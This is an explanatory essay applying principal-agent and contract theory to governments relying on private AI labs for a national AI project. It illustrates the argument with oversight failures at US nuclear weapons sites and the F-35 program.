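# Principal-agent problems between governments and private AI labs in a national AI project

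## What a government gives up when it relies on a private AI developer

A national AI project is a state's effort to obtain advanced artificial intelligence for purposes such as defense, intelligence or scientific research. A government may simply buy access to a model that a company already sells to other customers. It can also pay a company to develop something new, buy a share of the company, or gather researchers, computers and money into a single project under state direction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes both ends of this range, from a "Light-Touch" world, in which private firms develop AI with little interference, to a US National Project, in which the government races to build advanced systems and to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international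 halt. They consider both paths unacceptably dangerous, but they credit the national project with limiting the spread of advanced AI and centralizing the ability to impose safeguards. However, private companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, so a state has that ability only if it can get those companies or their staff to do what it wants.

A government that relies on a private AI lab faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out with some freedom of its own. When a defense ministry hires an AI lab to build a model that interprets satellite images, the ministry is the principal and the lab is the agent. Delegation causes trouble when the two want partly different things and the agent knows more. The lab has hidden information, which the ministry cannot observe, such as what a training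 run really costs and how often the model failed in internal tests. The lab can also take hidden actions, which the ministry cannot see, such as moving its best security engineers to a commercial product after signing the government contract.

Both are hard to fix in AI because a trained model is difficult to inspect. It consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can run the model, but reading them tells a buyer little about how it will behave. The developer shapes that behavior partly through safety training, a stage in which it teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. A government customer can question the finished model, but it does not see what the developer rewarded or left out, or which problems the developer noticed and judged tolerable.

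### Paying for results

The standard remedy for hidden action is to pay by results. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out a simple model of how closely a principal should tie pay to results. The agent chooses a level of effort, e, but the principal sees only an output x = e + ε, where ε is luck and measurement error, with variance σ². The contract pays the agent a fixed sum plus a share b of x. Since x depends partly on luck, a larger share makes the agent's income less certain. The agent has risk aversion r and will want more money for accepting that uncertainty.

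Suppose that effort costs the agent c·e²/2, so that c measures how fast extra effort becomes expensive. The agent works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c. The uncertainty in its income is equivalent to a loss of r·b²·σ²/2. Subtract both costs from the value of the effort and the two parties together are left with b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2. That sum is largest when

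b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

With r = 2 and c = 1, the best share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 if the government's tests track the lab's work fairly well (σ² = 0.5), and 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 if they track it poorly (σ² = 4.5). The lab's effort also falls from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas it would be 1 if the government could observe effort directly. The joint gain falls from 0.25 to 0.05, compared with a possible 0.5. A government that measures poorly should therefore tie very little of the lab's pay to results, and it will get little effort for its money.

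Muted incentives can arise even when the agent is not risk-averse, if the principal's benefit is hard to observe and effort is costly. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) makes this point in a footnote about large sales firms. It seems to apply to AI too. A large AI company may not be risk-averse in the way an employee is, and with r = 0 the formula gives b = 1, which implies that the lab should carry all the risk. But a government can't pay a lab a share of the national security its model produces, because nobody can say how large that contribution is.

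The bigger gap in the simple model is that it has only one task. A state wants capability from a lab, but also safety (the model behaves as intended, including in situations that nobody tested) and security (nobody steals the weights). Benchmarks measure capability tolerably well, but there is no similar way to count thefts that didn't happen. If the same researchers and chips serve all these ends, time spent on one leaves less for the others. A higher reward for capability then draws effort away from safety and security, even in a lab where everyone cares about them. Holmström cites the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as an example. BP encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to count. Slightly delaying the repair of a backup part looks almost harmless, so people put it off under pressure. He treats this as one likely cause of the spill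 among several.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an essential task cannot be measured and competes with a measurable task for the agent's attention, the best contract of this kind pays a fixed fee and no bonus, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the agent is willing to do a certain amount of work without extra reward, out of interest or pride. Up to that amount, the agent does not mind how it divides its time, so it can follow the principal's wishes.

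A flat fee buys safety only from a lab that already wants to provide some, which is a demanding assumption for AI. It also helps only if the state provides most of the lab's income. A lab with millions of commercial users has strong reasons to pursue capability whatever the terms of its government contract, and the state cannot weaken incentives that come from other customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two other instruments. A principal can restrict the agent's outside business, and should do so most severely when the inside work is hardest to measure. It can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one agent and the rest to another. A government could therefore bar its project lab from commercial sales, or give safety testing to a separate body. The ban would remove commercial revenue that helps pay for frontier models, and the separate body would still need to find out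 what the lab knows.

### Fixed price or cost-plus

Hidden information creates a different problem whenever a government chooses a type of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum and bears any overrun. *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, says that a firm-fixed-price contract gives the contractor "maximum incentive" to control costs. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee.

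Suppose a model costs either $6 billion or $10 billion to build, and only the lab knows which. The government can ensure that the lab accepts by offering a fixed price of $10 billion, but if the true cost is $6 billion, the lab keeps $4 billion that the government didn't need to pay. Economists call this an information rent, because the lab earns it purely by knowing more than the government. Cost-plus payment, which reimburses the lab's actual costs and adds a fee, removes the rent but also removes any reason for the lab to keep costs down.

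Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out the best compromise in 1986. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey of the research behind that year's economics prize, describes it as a menu of contracts from which the firm chooses. The firm with the lowest costs picks a fixed price and keeps its savings. Firms with higher costs pick contracts under which the state shares the overruns. The state tolerates some waste in high-cost firms so that low-cost firms gain less by posing as high-cost ones. A full menu would be hard to draw up, but offering just two contracts, one fixed-price and one cost-reimbursing, can secure at least three quarters of the full menu's benefit under certain simplifying assumptions.

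When the government cannot verify quality, a fixed price gives the supplier a reason to skimp. Laffont and Tirole found that a buyer with a strong concern for quality should then lean toward cost-plus, if the buyer discovers quality only after the purchase and the supplier's managers care mainly about the near term. If buyers can judge quality beforehand, the supplier needs it to win sales, and the problem largely goes away. A ministry can mostly judge capability beforehand, since it can try out several models in an afternoon, but dangerous behavior may come to light only after months of use, or never. A fixed-price contract therefore best protects the treasury but is also the most likely to erode safety, while a state that chooses cost-plus for safety's sake pays for the overruns.

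### What the contract leaves out

Every contract is incomplete, meaning that it cannot specify what happens in every case. An agreement written when models only answered questions, for example, may not cover whether a later version is allowed to operate a ministry's computers unattended. Whoever controls the asset decides what the contract leaves open. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recounts how he and Sanford Grossman came in 1983 to see ownership as the right to make those decisions.

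Hart gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine, with a long contract to buy its coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention it. The mine may be within its rights to deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. The plant cannot buy elsewhere because hauling coal from a distance would cost too much. Economists call this hold-up. It results from lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that has become hard to replace and therefore has bargaining power. An intelligence agency is locked in when its software, security approvals and analysts' habits are all built around one company's model.

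A government can also become locked in when an AI system succeeds. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that once AI has replaced human expertise in an administration, the lost skills and sunk costs make it hard for the state to renegotiate or take the task back. They treat the AI system as the agent, rather than the company behind it, but the company benefits from the same dependence. By the time the contract is due for renewal, the officials who could have done the work without AI may have left.

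The power plant's owner can avoid this problem by buying the mine, and can then order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. Hart sees two limits to this solution. The mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for improvements because the owner can take much of the gain. The purchase also achieves little if the manager is indispensable, because she can still demand a huge raise to follow orders. Both limits matter a great deal for AI. A government that acquired a lab's weights could run the current model indefinitely, but it would need the researchers to build the next one, and they can resign.

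Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied whether governments should run prisons themselves or contract them out. A private operator can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards, because contracts specify food and hygiene but cannot fully specify the quality of staff. They concluded that the case for private operation is weak where such hidden savings do grave harm, and they reached the same conclusion about the army, police and foreign policy. Private operation does better where innovation matters most and where competition penalizes poor quality. Frontier AI carries hidden risks but also requires innovation, so the theory identifies the trade-off without settling whether the state should build AI itself.

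Hart concedes that the theory also has a gap. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that fully rational parties could write a contract that makes honesty the best choice through a procedure of announcements, challenges and fines. Ownership would then hardly matter. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way. He concludes that people are not fully rational, and he has since adopted a different foundation for the theory.

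### Penalties, and whether anyone would impose them

A state that can neither measure the lab's work nor own it can still threaten. If a lab weighs only money, it keeps a promise when

p·F ≥ g,

where p is the chance that the government detects a breach, F is the penalty and g is what the lab gains from the breach. Say that a lab would save $40 million by skipping security measures it has promised, and that the penalty is $500 million. With a 5 percent chance of detection the expected penalty is $25 million, and the lab skips them. At 10 percent it is $50 million, and the lab complies.

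A legislature may prefer to raise the penalty, F, because that costs less than hiring more inspectors. Holmström describes a theoretical example by James Mirrlees in which a principal punishes only very bad results. By making the punishment ever harsher and rarer, the principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal contract, though Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

A large penalty deters a lab only if the government could bear to impose it. Suppose a lab would gain $40 million by breaking a promise, inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching it, and the penalty is a ban from public contracts that would cost the lab $500 million. If the ban were certain to follow detection, the expected penalty would be $50 million, enough to deter the lab. But if the ban would also leave an agency without a working system for a year, the lab may guess that the government would impose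 it only one time in five. The expected penalty then falls to $10 million, and the lab breaks its promise. Doubling the penalty to $1 billion would raise the expected penalty to $20 million at most, and probably less, since a harsher ban would hurt the agency more. It would work better to hold back a $400 million payment until the government has inspected the work. At the same 10 percent chance of detection, the lab's expected loss would equal its $40 million gain, and the government could keep the money without disrupting the agency. A second supplier would also help, because the government could then dismiss the first more easily.

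### More than one authority

A government is rarely a single principal. A lab might answer at once to a military customer that wants fewer refusals, a testing office that wants more caution and a trade ministry that wants exports. Economists call this situation common agency, after Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986), which models principals who each announce their own rewards without coordinating. The agent responds only to the total. If the testing office offers $5 million for a month's delay and the military offers $5 million for skipping it, the payments give the lab no reason to prefer either.

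Their main result is that the principals between them induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but that action is generally not the one they would have chosen together. The exception is when, acting together, they could have achieved the ideal result at the same cost as if they could observe everything the agent did. Divided authority therefore does harm where hidden action is already causing losses. Agencies might manage without coordinating if they could observe a lab's work clearly, but in frontier AI they mostly cannot.

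The overseer may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of the company it oversees. A testing office whose staff need a lab's goodwill for access to its models, and hope to work there one day, may soften a bad report. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) links capture to hidden information. It finds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, with inefficiency measured by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. This makes sense because an overseer can quietly favor a company only in matters that the legislature cannot check. The paper's remedy is to reduce what companies stand to gain from the overseer's decisions, partly by giving regulated firms weaker financial incentives, which is also advisable when safety goes unmeasured.

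### The lab also has to trust the state

So far the government has been the principal, but it can also be the agent. A developer may sell its model with usage restrictions, terms that forbid certain uses, such as spying on citizens. After delivery, the developer depends on officials to follow those terms in places it cannot enter. The lab is the principal with respect to these restrictions, and the hidden action is what government analysts type into classified systems.

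How much the developer can see depends largely on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data center belonging to the developer or a computing company, and the government reaches it over a network. The developer can usually keep control of the weights, update the model and cut off access, though secrecy rules may limit what it learns about the use. In an on-site deployment, the weights sit on the government's own machines, which may have no outside connection. The developer may then be unable to see how the model is used or to shut it off. The effects of safety training remain in the weights, so the model will still tend to refuse requests it has learned to refuse, unless someone with the weights retrains it.

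The condition p·F ≥ g applies to the government as well, but the lab is poorly placed to satisfy it. The lab is unlikely to detect a breach, and its main penalty is to withdraw its service, which it may not be able to afford if the government is a large customer. The government can also classify the evidence, change the law or threaten the lab's other business. Under an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, the government helps set its own limits. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War fought over whether a lab may insist on narrower ones.

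This freedom also has a downside for the government. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the problem for a regulator that cannot commit to future terms. When a firm invests in technology that lowers its future costs, the regulator is tempted to respond by paying the firm less. A firm that expects this invests too little. A lab that expects the state to seize its model weights, or to override its restrictions after delivery, has similar reasons to hold back. It might offer the government an older model, refuse on-site deployment, or focus on customers who cannot rewrite the terms.

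## The American nuclear weapons laboratories: state property run by contractors

In Hart's theory, a buyer can protect itself by owning whatever its supplier works on. The United States has owned its nuclear weapons laboratories and factories since the Second World War but hires companies and universities to run them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. Because the government owned the plant, no operator could demand better terms by threatening to withhold it. Officials still missed serious problems at these sites, and sometimes did nothing about problems they knew of.

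### The wartime contracts

The model dates from the Manhattan Project, the US Army's program to build an atomic bomb. The Army owned the land, the factories and the nuclear materials, and it took the patents. It lacked the engineers to run a plutonium industry, and many academic physicists did not want to become soldiers, so it hired both through contractors. DuPont, the chemical company, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. The University of California employed the scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

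DuPont did not seek the job. A Senate inquiry in the 1930s had attacked the company for profiting from munitions in the First World War, and its directors did not want to face that charge again, so they accepted reimbursement of costs and a fee of one dollar. They also wanted the government to bear the financial risk of an untried and dangerous process, and they wanted to leave after the war, which DuPont did in 1946. The university also took no profit and regarded the laboratory as war service. It handled payroll and purchasing, while the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, answered to General Leslie Groves of the Army. At first the university's business officers did not know what the laboratory was for, so in this case the agent knew less than the principal.

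The one-dollar fee tied practically none of DuPont's pay to results, so the company gained nothing by saving money or by skimping. The lack of incentive to skimp proved useful at Hanford, where DuPont's engineers gave the first large reactor 2,004 channels for uranium fuel, although the physicists' design called for about 1,500. A company working for a fixed price would have had a good reason to leave the extra channels out. In September 1944 the reactor lost power soon after it started, because a by-product of fission was absorbing its neutrons. The operators overcame the problem by loading the extra channels with fuel.

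Cost reimbursement worked in wartime partly because both contractors wanted to win the war and would have worked hard anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat fee depends on this condition. Groves could also settle disputes quickly and had plenty of money.

### How the arrangement works now

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created within the Department of Energy under a 1999 law, now runs the weapons complex. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counts eight laboratories and factories that contractors operate for NNSA. NNSA spent $11 billion through these contracts in fiscal 2016, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2018).

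Each site has a field office of federal staff who oversee the contractor. They are somewhat like the resident inspectors at civilian power reactors, except that they work for the site's owner. NNSA reimburses the contractor's costs, grades its performance every year and pays a fee based on the grade. The same basic scheme applied at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a history of the site, notes that the operators were protected from most financial risks and that their profit depended on subjective ratings.

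The contractor must also run a contractor assurance system, under which it inspects its own work, ranks the problems by seriousness, fixes them and reports to the government. The government is supposed to inspect more closely where the system is weak. A few dozen officials cannot watch thousands of workers, so they have to rely partly on the contractor's self-inspection. But the contractor, which knows more about its work than the officials do, then supplies much of the evidence they use to judge it.

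Finally, the government can put the operating contract out to bid. Most employees stay when the operator changes, so the state can dismiss the management without losing the scientists. This does much to solve Hart's problem of the indispensable manager, but rebidding is still a clumsy threat. In November 2021, NNSA awarded a single contract for two weapons plants, Pantex in Texas and Y-12 in Tennessee. After a bid protest, it scrapped the award and started again with separate contracts, as Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* recounts.

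About 90 percent of the Department of Energy's budget goes to contracts and large building projects. GAO put the department's contract management on its high-risk list in 1990 because weak oversight had left the department vulnerable to fraud and waste. GAO narrowed the entry in 2009 and 2013 as parts of the department improved, but NNSA's contracts and largest projects stayed on the list.

### Rocky Flats: officials who shared the contractor's aims

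Rocky Flats made plutonium parts for nuclear bombs from 1952 to 1989. Rockwell International, an aerospace company, ran it during its last years of production. On June 6, 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided the plant to look for environmental crimes. They took 135 boxes of records from the site and another 49 from Department of Energy offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to breaking hazardous waste and water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

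Department officials had known for years that the site was in trouble. An internal memo of July 1986, which A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado quotes, treated an agreement with environmental regulators as a convenient distraction from "how really bad the site is." The fullest account of the officials' conduct is the 1992 report of Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2, which heard the criminal evidence. When a new federal plant manager arrived in November 1985, about 55 department employees worked at the plant, two of whom worked part-time on environment and safety. In his first week, the manager signed a lengthy waste permit application without reading it. Rockwell often drafted the department's letters to regulators and reporters, and officials had them retyped on government letterhead.

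The jurors also found that between 1985 and 1989 the department left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's performance bonuses. The bonuses were worth millions of dollars, and Rockwell could earn them most easily by meeting production goals and ignoring the law. This is a crude form of the multitask problem, since the principal did not try to reward the neglected task. Regional managers also did not budget for the compliance work that Rockwell told them was necessary. Officials refused nearly all requests by state and federal regulators to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction.

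These are the conclusions of a grand jury, and no trial tested them. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the department, but prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain for months. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported that congressional investigators later criticized the settlement, calculating that the fine was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned at the plant from 1987 to 1989, while it was polluting illegally. Not all of those earnings came from breaking the law, but a fine that leaves the operator with a profit for the period is a weak deterrent, even if detection is certain.

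Hidden information explains only part of this failure. The department and Rockwell both wanted bomb parts, and both would have had to slow production to obey the law. The information was kept from regulators and the public. Because the EPA could not fine another federal agency, state ownership shielded the contractor from a regulator that might have punished a private factory.

The difficulty continued after EG&G, an engineering company, took over as contractor in January 1990. During talks in 1991 over a new compliance agreement, the department refused to accept penalties and, the Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 report alleges, implied that EG&G would resign if the agreement contained any. EG&G owned nothing on the site, but it had some bargaining power because the government needed somebody to run the site.

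### Y-12: a list of broken equipment every day

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including a nun, cut through three fences there and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that a fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of service for about six months. Y-12 put cameras in a category that allowed delayed repairs, while Pantex classified them as critical. Another camera captured the intruders, but the officer operating it did not notice them. When the intruders hammered on the wall, guards took them for maintenance workers. One contractor managed the cameras and alarms, and another supplied the guards,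 who often learned that equipment was broken only when they tried to use it.

Federal officials and the contractor both received a daily report of all degraded equipment, but neither worked out the combined effect of the failures. When the inspector general's staff asked the officials why they had not demanded repairs, they said they "could no longer intervene" under the contractor assurance system. They believed they had no power to act as long as the contractor had identified a fault and put a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. One official had been instructed to evaluate only whether the mission got done, not how the contractor did its work. Money was also a factor. NNSA had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building, and the guard contractor had cut patrols after the agency told the site to expect less funding.

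Meanwhile, headquarters thought Y-12 was one of its better sites. The field office sent headquarters favorable quarterly reports, but based them on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The officials needed the authority to order a repair and the time to consider twenty small faults together, and more reports of that kind would hardly have helped.

NNSA gave the operator 30 days to show why it should keep its contract, and the Department of Energy sent inspectors to test the guards. The test and its answers leaked, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012). Someone found a copy in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that many employees of the guard company, including captains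 and lieutenants, had received it. Investigators found no evidence of an intent to cheat, but they doubted the witnesses who denied any such intent.

### Los Alamos: a heavy penalty after the accident

In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos ruptured in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed the waste with an organic cat litter to absorb liquid, and the litter reacted with nitrate salts in the drum. The repository stopped taking waste for almost three years.

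Federal officials do not appear to have known that the mixture was dangerous. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defense company Lockheed Martin, discussed the accident in testimony to Congress. In *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (2016), he cites a departmental review that described a complex web of responsibilities and several missed chances to prevent the rupture. The work involved the laboratory's operator, a waste subcontractor, and separate federal offices at Los Alamos and the repository, and each could assume that another had checked the drum. Augustine had seen similar lapses in accountability when he reviewed the Y-12 break-in.

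This time NNSA cut the operator's fee by more than $50 million, to about a tenth of the amount available for that year. The operator was a partnership that included the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel. In December 2015 NNSA told the partnership that it had not earned another contract extension. The threat to replace the operator was credible because the laboratory and its staff would remain. Even so, a new operator did not take over until November 2018, almost five years after the accident, and the new group also included the University of California.

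### The complaint of the Augustine-Mies panel

Congress had already asked a panel led by Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies to examine how the government ran the weapons complex. The panel reported in November 2014, and the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview Appendices* (2016) reproduces its summary. The panel found that the weapons were safe and reliable and that the quality of the science had not declined. But it judged the management inefficient and ineffective, and found that federal oversight was burdensome yet failed to hold anyone accountable.

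Oversight can work badly when many people have the power to object and nobody is responsible for the whole. *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), the House Armed Services Committee's record of a March 2014 hearing, includes a complaint from a field official who took direction from five organizations. Headquarters staff could stop work on safety or security grounds but were not responsible for delivering weapons, so they had an incentive to eliminate even small risks. Contractors answered audits and requests for data, and compliance checks replaced the earlier exchange of candid technical advice.

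The panel wanted fewer audits and a single director with clear authority. It thought yearly award fees diverted effort from the mission, and wanted NNSA to replace them with fixed fees and longer contracts that could be extended for good performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend something similar for work that is hard to measure.

The Energy Secretary's advisory board supported dropping the incentive fee, which it thought gave the government little leverage over operations. The national laboratory directors were more guarded. They did not want to rely on award fees alone but asked for a wider range of incentives and consequences. At the 2014 hearing, Representative Mac Thornberry defended the reason for separating NNSA from the rest of the department. He recalled that before the 1999 law, officials throughout the department had second-guessed the people making weapons. He agreed that the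 separation had not worked, but he feared a return to the old system. He also asked why, if a strong Secretary was the answer, the Secretary had not already fixed the problems.

The break-in at Y-12 raises a more serious objection. Afterward, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General warned that efforts to reduce federal oversight of the weapons complex needed careful consideration, especially on security. Officials at Y-12 had been told to leave the contractor's methods alone, so nobody made the contractor fix a broken camera. The panel's proposal therefore depends on the remaining overseers having technical competence and the power to give orders. Both co-chairs cited Naval Reactors, the part of NNSA that develops propulsion for warships, as a success. It also uses contractors, but it has a strong technical culture and answers to both the energy and defense departments. Thornberry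 noted that it had recently had a cheating scandal of its own.

### The record since 2014

Reform has been slow. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) concluded that experts' many recommendations over the years had not led to sustained improvement. In 2022 an internal NNSA team repeated much of the panel's case against yearly fees, which the team said can put a contractor's profits in conflict with national security, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 26 No. 41*. The team proposed five-year contracts with extensions that the contractor must earn. In February 2025, GAO found that NNSA was not monitoring how relevant reforms affected the risk of fraud and waste.

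Self-inspection remains a weak point. GAO (2015) found that NNSA lacked a full policy for using information from contractor assurance systems, three years after the Y-12 officials had blamed such a system for their inaction. In 2022, auditors found that three of seven NNSA contractors disputed NNSA's position that their contracts made them responsible for overseeing their subcontractors' cybersecurity (Defense One, 2022).

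GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) found much the same problems in the department's cleanup office, which is separate from NNSA. Field offices at Hanford and Idaho had rated their contractors' assurance systems effective without defining "effective" or setting any criteria. At Hanford, the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed 13 of 33 sampled issues in the two most serious categories. At Idaho, workers had 15 radiological incidents in eight months before the contractor identified a trend. An official there said the system could be considered a success for finding the trend or a failure for taking so long. Headquarters had not followed its schedule for assessing the field offices since 2020, and the cleanup office had not used its contracts to hold the three contractors GAO examined accountable for their assurance systems.

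GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) put overruns on NNSA's major construction projects at $4.8 billion as of June 2025, up from $2.1 billion in its 2023 assessment. Delays across the projects grew from 9 years to 30. GAO blames contractors only in part, and also cites management, vendors and input prices.

### How an AI lab differs

The US government owned Hanford and Los Alamos, and nobody else could lawfully buy what they made. When it replaced an operator, it kept the buildings, the materials and most of the staff. A frontier AI company owns its model weights, employs its researchers directly, and may rent or own its computers. A government that dismisses the company loses access to all of these unless it has bought them or arranged to take them over. The wartime program is therefore weaker evidence that a government can direct private talent than some people who call for a "Manhattan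 Project for AI" suggest.

The weapons contractors also had no commercial version of their product, so they didn't have to divide their best engineers between government and commercial work, as an AI lab does. But because the state was the only customer, no outside buyer could discover a fault at Rocky Flats or compare its work with a rival's. Millions of people use commercial AI models and find some of their defects, though they can't test a version that runs only on classified networks.

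Nationalizing a lab would give the government the right to enter the building and read the records. The government would still need officials who understood the records and had the power to stop work, and a department that wanted them to use that power. At Rocky Flats the department preferred to keep production going, and at Y-12 the officials thought they had no power to stop work.

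## The F-35 fighter: a buyer tied to one supplier

The US government could replace the operator of Los Alamos because it owned the laboratory and most of the staff stayed. It cannot do the same with the F-35, the stealth fighter that its Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps fly. Lockheed Martin designed the aircraft, builds it and manages much of its maintenance, while Pratt & Whitney supplies the engine. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office oversees both companies but lacks some of the technical information it would need to hire anyone else.

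The F-35 is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that operating and maintaining the American fleet until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion. The estimated cost of developing and buying the aircraft rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in 2023, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Part of the recent increase pays for upgrades that the original plan did not include.

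### How the Pentagon lost its alternatives

In 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed's design over Boeing's and gave Lockheed the whole program. It hoped to save money by using one basic aircraft for three services, but this also made all three depend on the same company. By then there were few other companies to turn to. After the Cold War, Pentagon officials had warned the industry that shrinking budgets would not support every firm, and many firms merged. In a 2022 report on competition, the Pentagon counted 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors (companies that deal directly with the government and manage the other suppliers) in the 1990s and only five by the time of the report. For several years Congress funded the development of a second F-35 engine, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce, but the Pentagon canceled it in 2011 to save money.

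Production began in 2006, long before testing was complete. The final phase of the original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. Lockheed has delivered every batch of aircraft with major deviations from the contract's specifications, such as parts that crack or corrode too early. Of 830 distinct deviations, 475 were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Program officials told GAO that the deviations were largely due to the overlap between development and production. The overlap also weakened the government's bargaining position, because it already owned hundreds of unfinished aircraft and needed Lockheed to finish them.

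The program also failed to secure all the technical data it would need, including the drawings, repair instructions and software that let someone other than the supplier maintain the aircraft. The best time to buy this data is during the competition, when a bidder that asks too high a price may lose. GAO had warned in 2006, after similar trouble with other aircraft, that the Pentagon had the most leverage early on. In 2014, GAO recommended a long-term plan for the F-35's data, and the Pentagon agreed but has still not fully carried one out. By 2023, many projects to let military mechanics do more of the work had never started, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. Mechanics still need contractors' help to repair serious corrosion.

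Finally, Lockheed and its suppliers spread the work over nearly every state, so many members of Congress have F-35 jobs in their districts. For fiscal 2020, Congress funded 98 aircraft although the Pentagon had requested 78. Lawmakers also had military reasons for the increase, but a threat to cut orders is less credible when Congress keeps adding to them. The program also has nearly 100 rules for sharing costs with foreign partners, and officials need the consent of every affected country to depart from one.

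### Bonuses for late aircraft

Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, compared with 61 days in 2023, and the main cause was a late package of new computers and software. The program office began accepting aircraft that could not fight so that more than 100 fighters would not sit parked at Lockheed's plants. It had accepted 174 by May 2025, withholding about $5 million on each until Lockheed met certain conditions. Withholding payment this way can work without disrupting the buyer, but the sum is small for a fighter that costs roughly $80 million or more.

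Meanwhile, the program office paid Lockheed hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees. Under the contract for aircraft delivered between 2021 and 2024, Lockheed could earn part of the fee for punctuality even if an aircraft was 60 days late. For later batches, officials realized that Lockheed would miss most of that fee. Instead of keeping the money, they changed the contract so that Lockheed could earn some of it in other ways. More than $100 million went to software laboratories, and a similar amount to repairs, hardware and test equipment for the delayed upgrade. These payments may have helped with the causes of the delay, but a supplier has less reason to deliver on time if it expects another chance to earn the fee it loses by being late.

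Pratt & Whitney's contract included a penalty for late engines, which cost the company over $10 million. But the company earned much more than that in bonuses for passing quality tests and keeping assembly hours down. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late.

The problem continued after delivery. A fighter is "mission capable" when it can fly at least one of its assigned types of mission, and "full mission capable" when it can fly all of them. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the American fleet's mission capable rate fell from 67 to 44 percent, and its full mission capable rate fell from 38 to 25 percent. GAO found that from 2020 to 2023 the program office nevertheless paid Lockheed over $114 million in fees for readiness and the supply of parts, out of about $269 million available.

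The contract allowed officials to adjust the readiness figures for problems outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance that the military had put off. In 19 of 39 performance periods, the adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher fee bracket. The company received over $55 million for full mission capability, whereas the unadjusted figures would have earned it about $30 million. GAO found that the adjustments appeared valid under the contract. In Holmström's terms, they made the measure depend less on luck, which is normally a good reason to tie more pay to it. But the thresholds were already well below what the services required, so the fees rewarded inadequate performance.

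Officials explained the low thresholds by saying that the contractor "has a lot of leverage in negotiations." In 2024 they dropped readiness from the bonus scheme and paid bonuses only for the supply of parts. They set the target at 77 percent, down from 82 percent in the last quarter of 2023, when the actual rate was 76 percent. The new bonus was partly meant to keep Lockheed negotiating the next contract. Stassis (2025) reported in *Lockheed still paid $1.7 billion despite poor readiness rate of F-35s* that the Pentagon had paid Lockheed that amount by July 2025 despite the fleet's poor performance. The Pentagon's inspector general criticized the 2024 contract for including no readiness requirement and advised adding such requirements. The Pentagon rejected the advice, partly because changing the contract would take lengthy negotiations.

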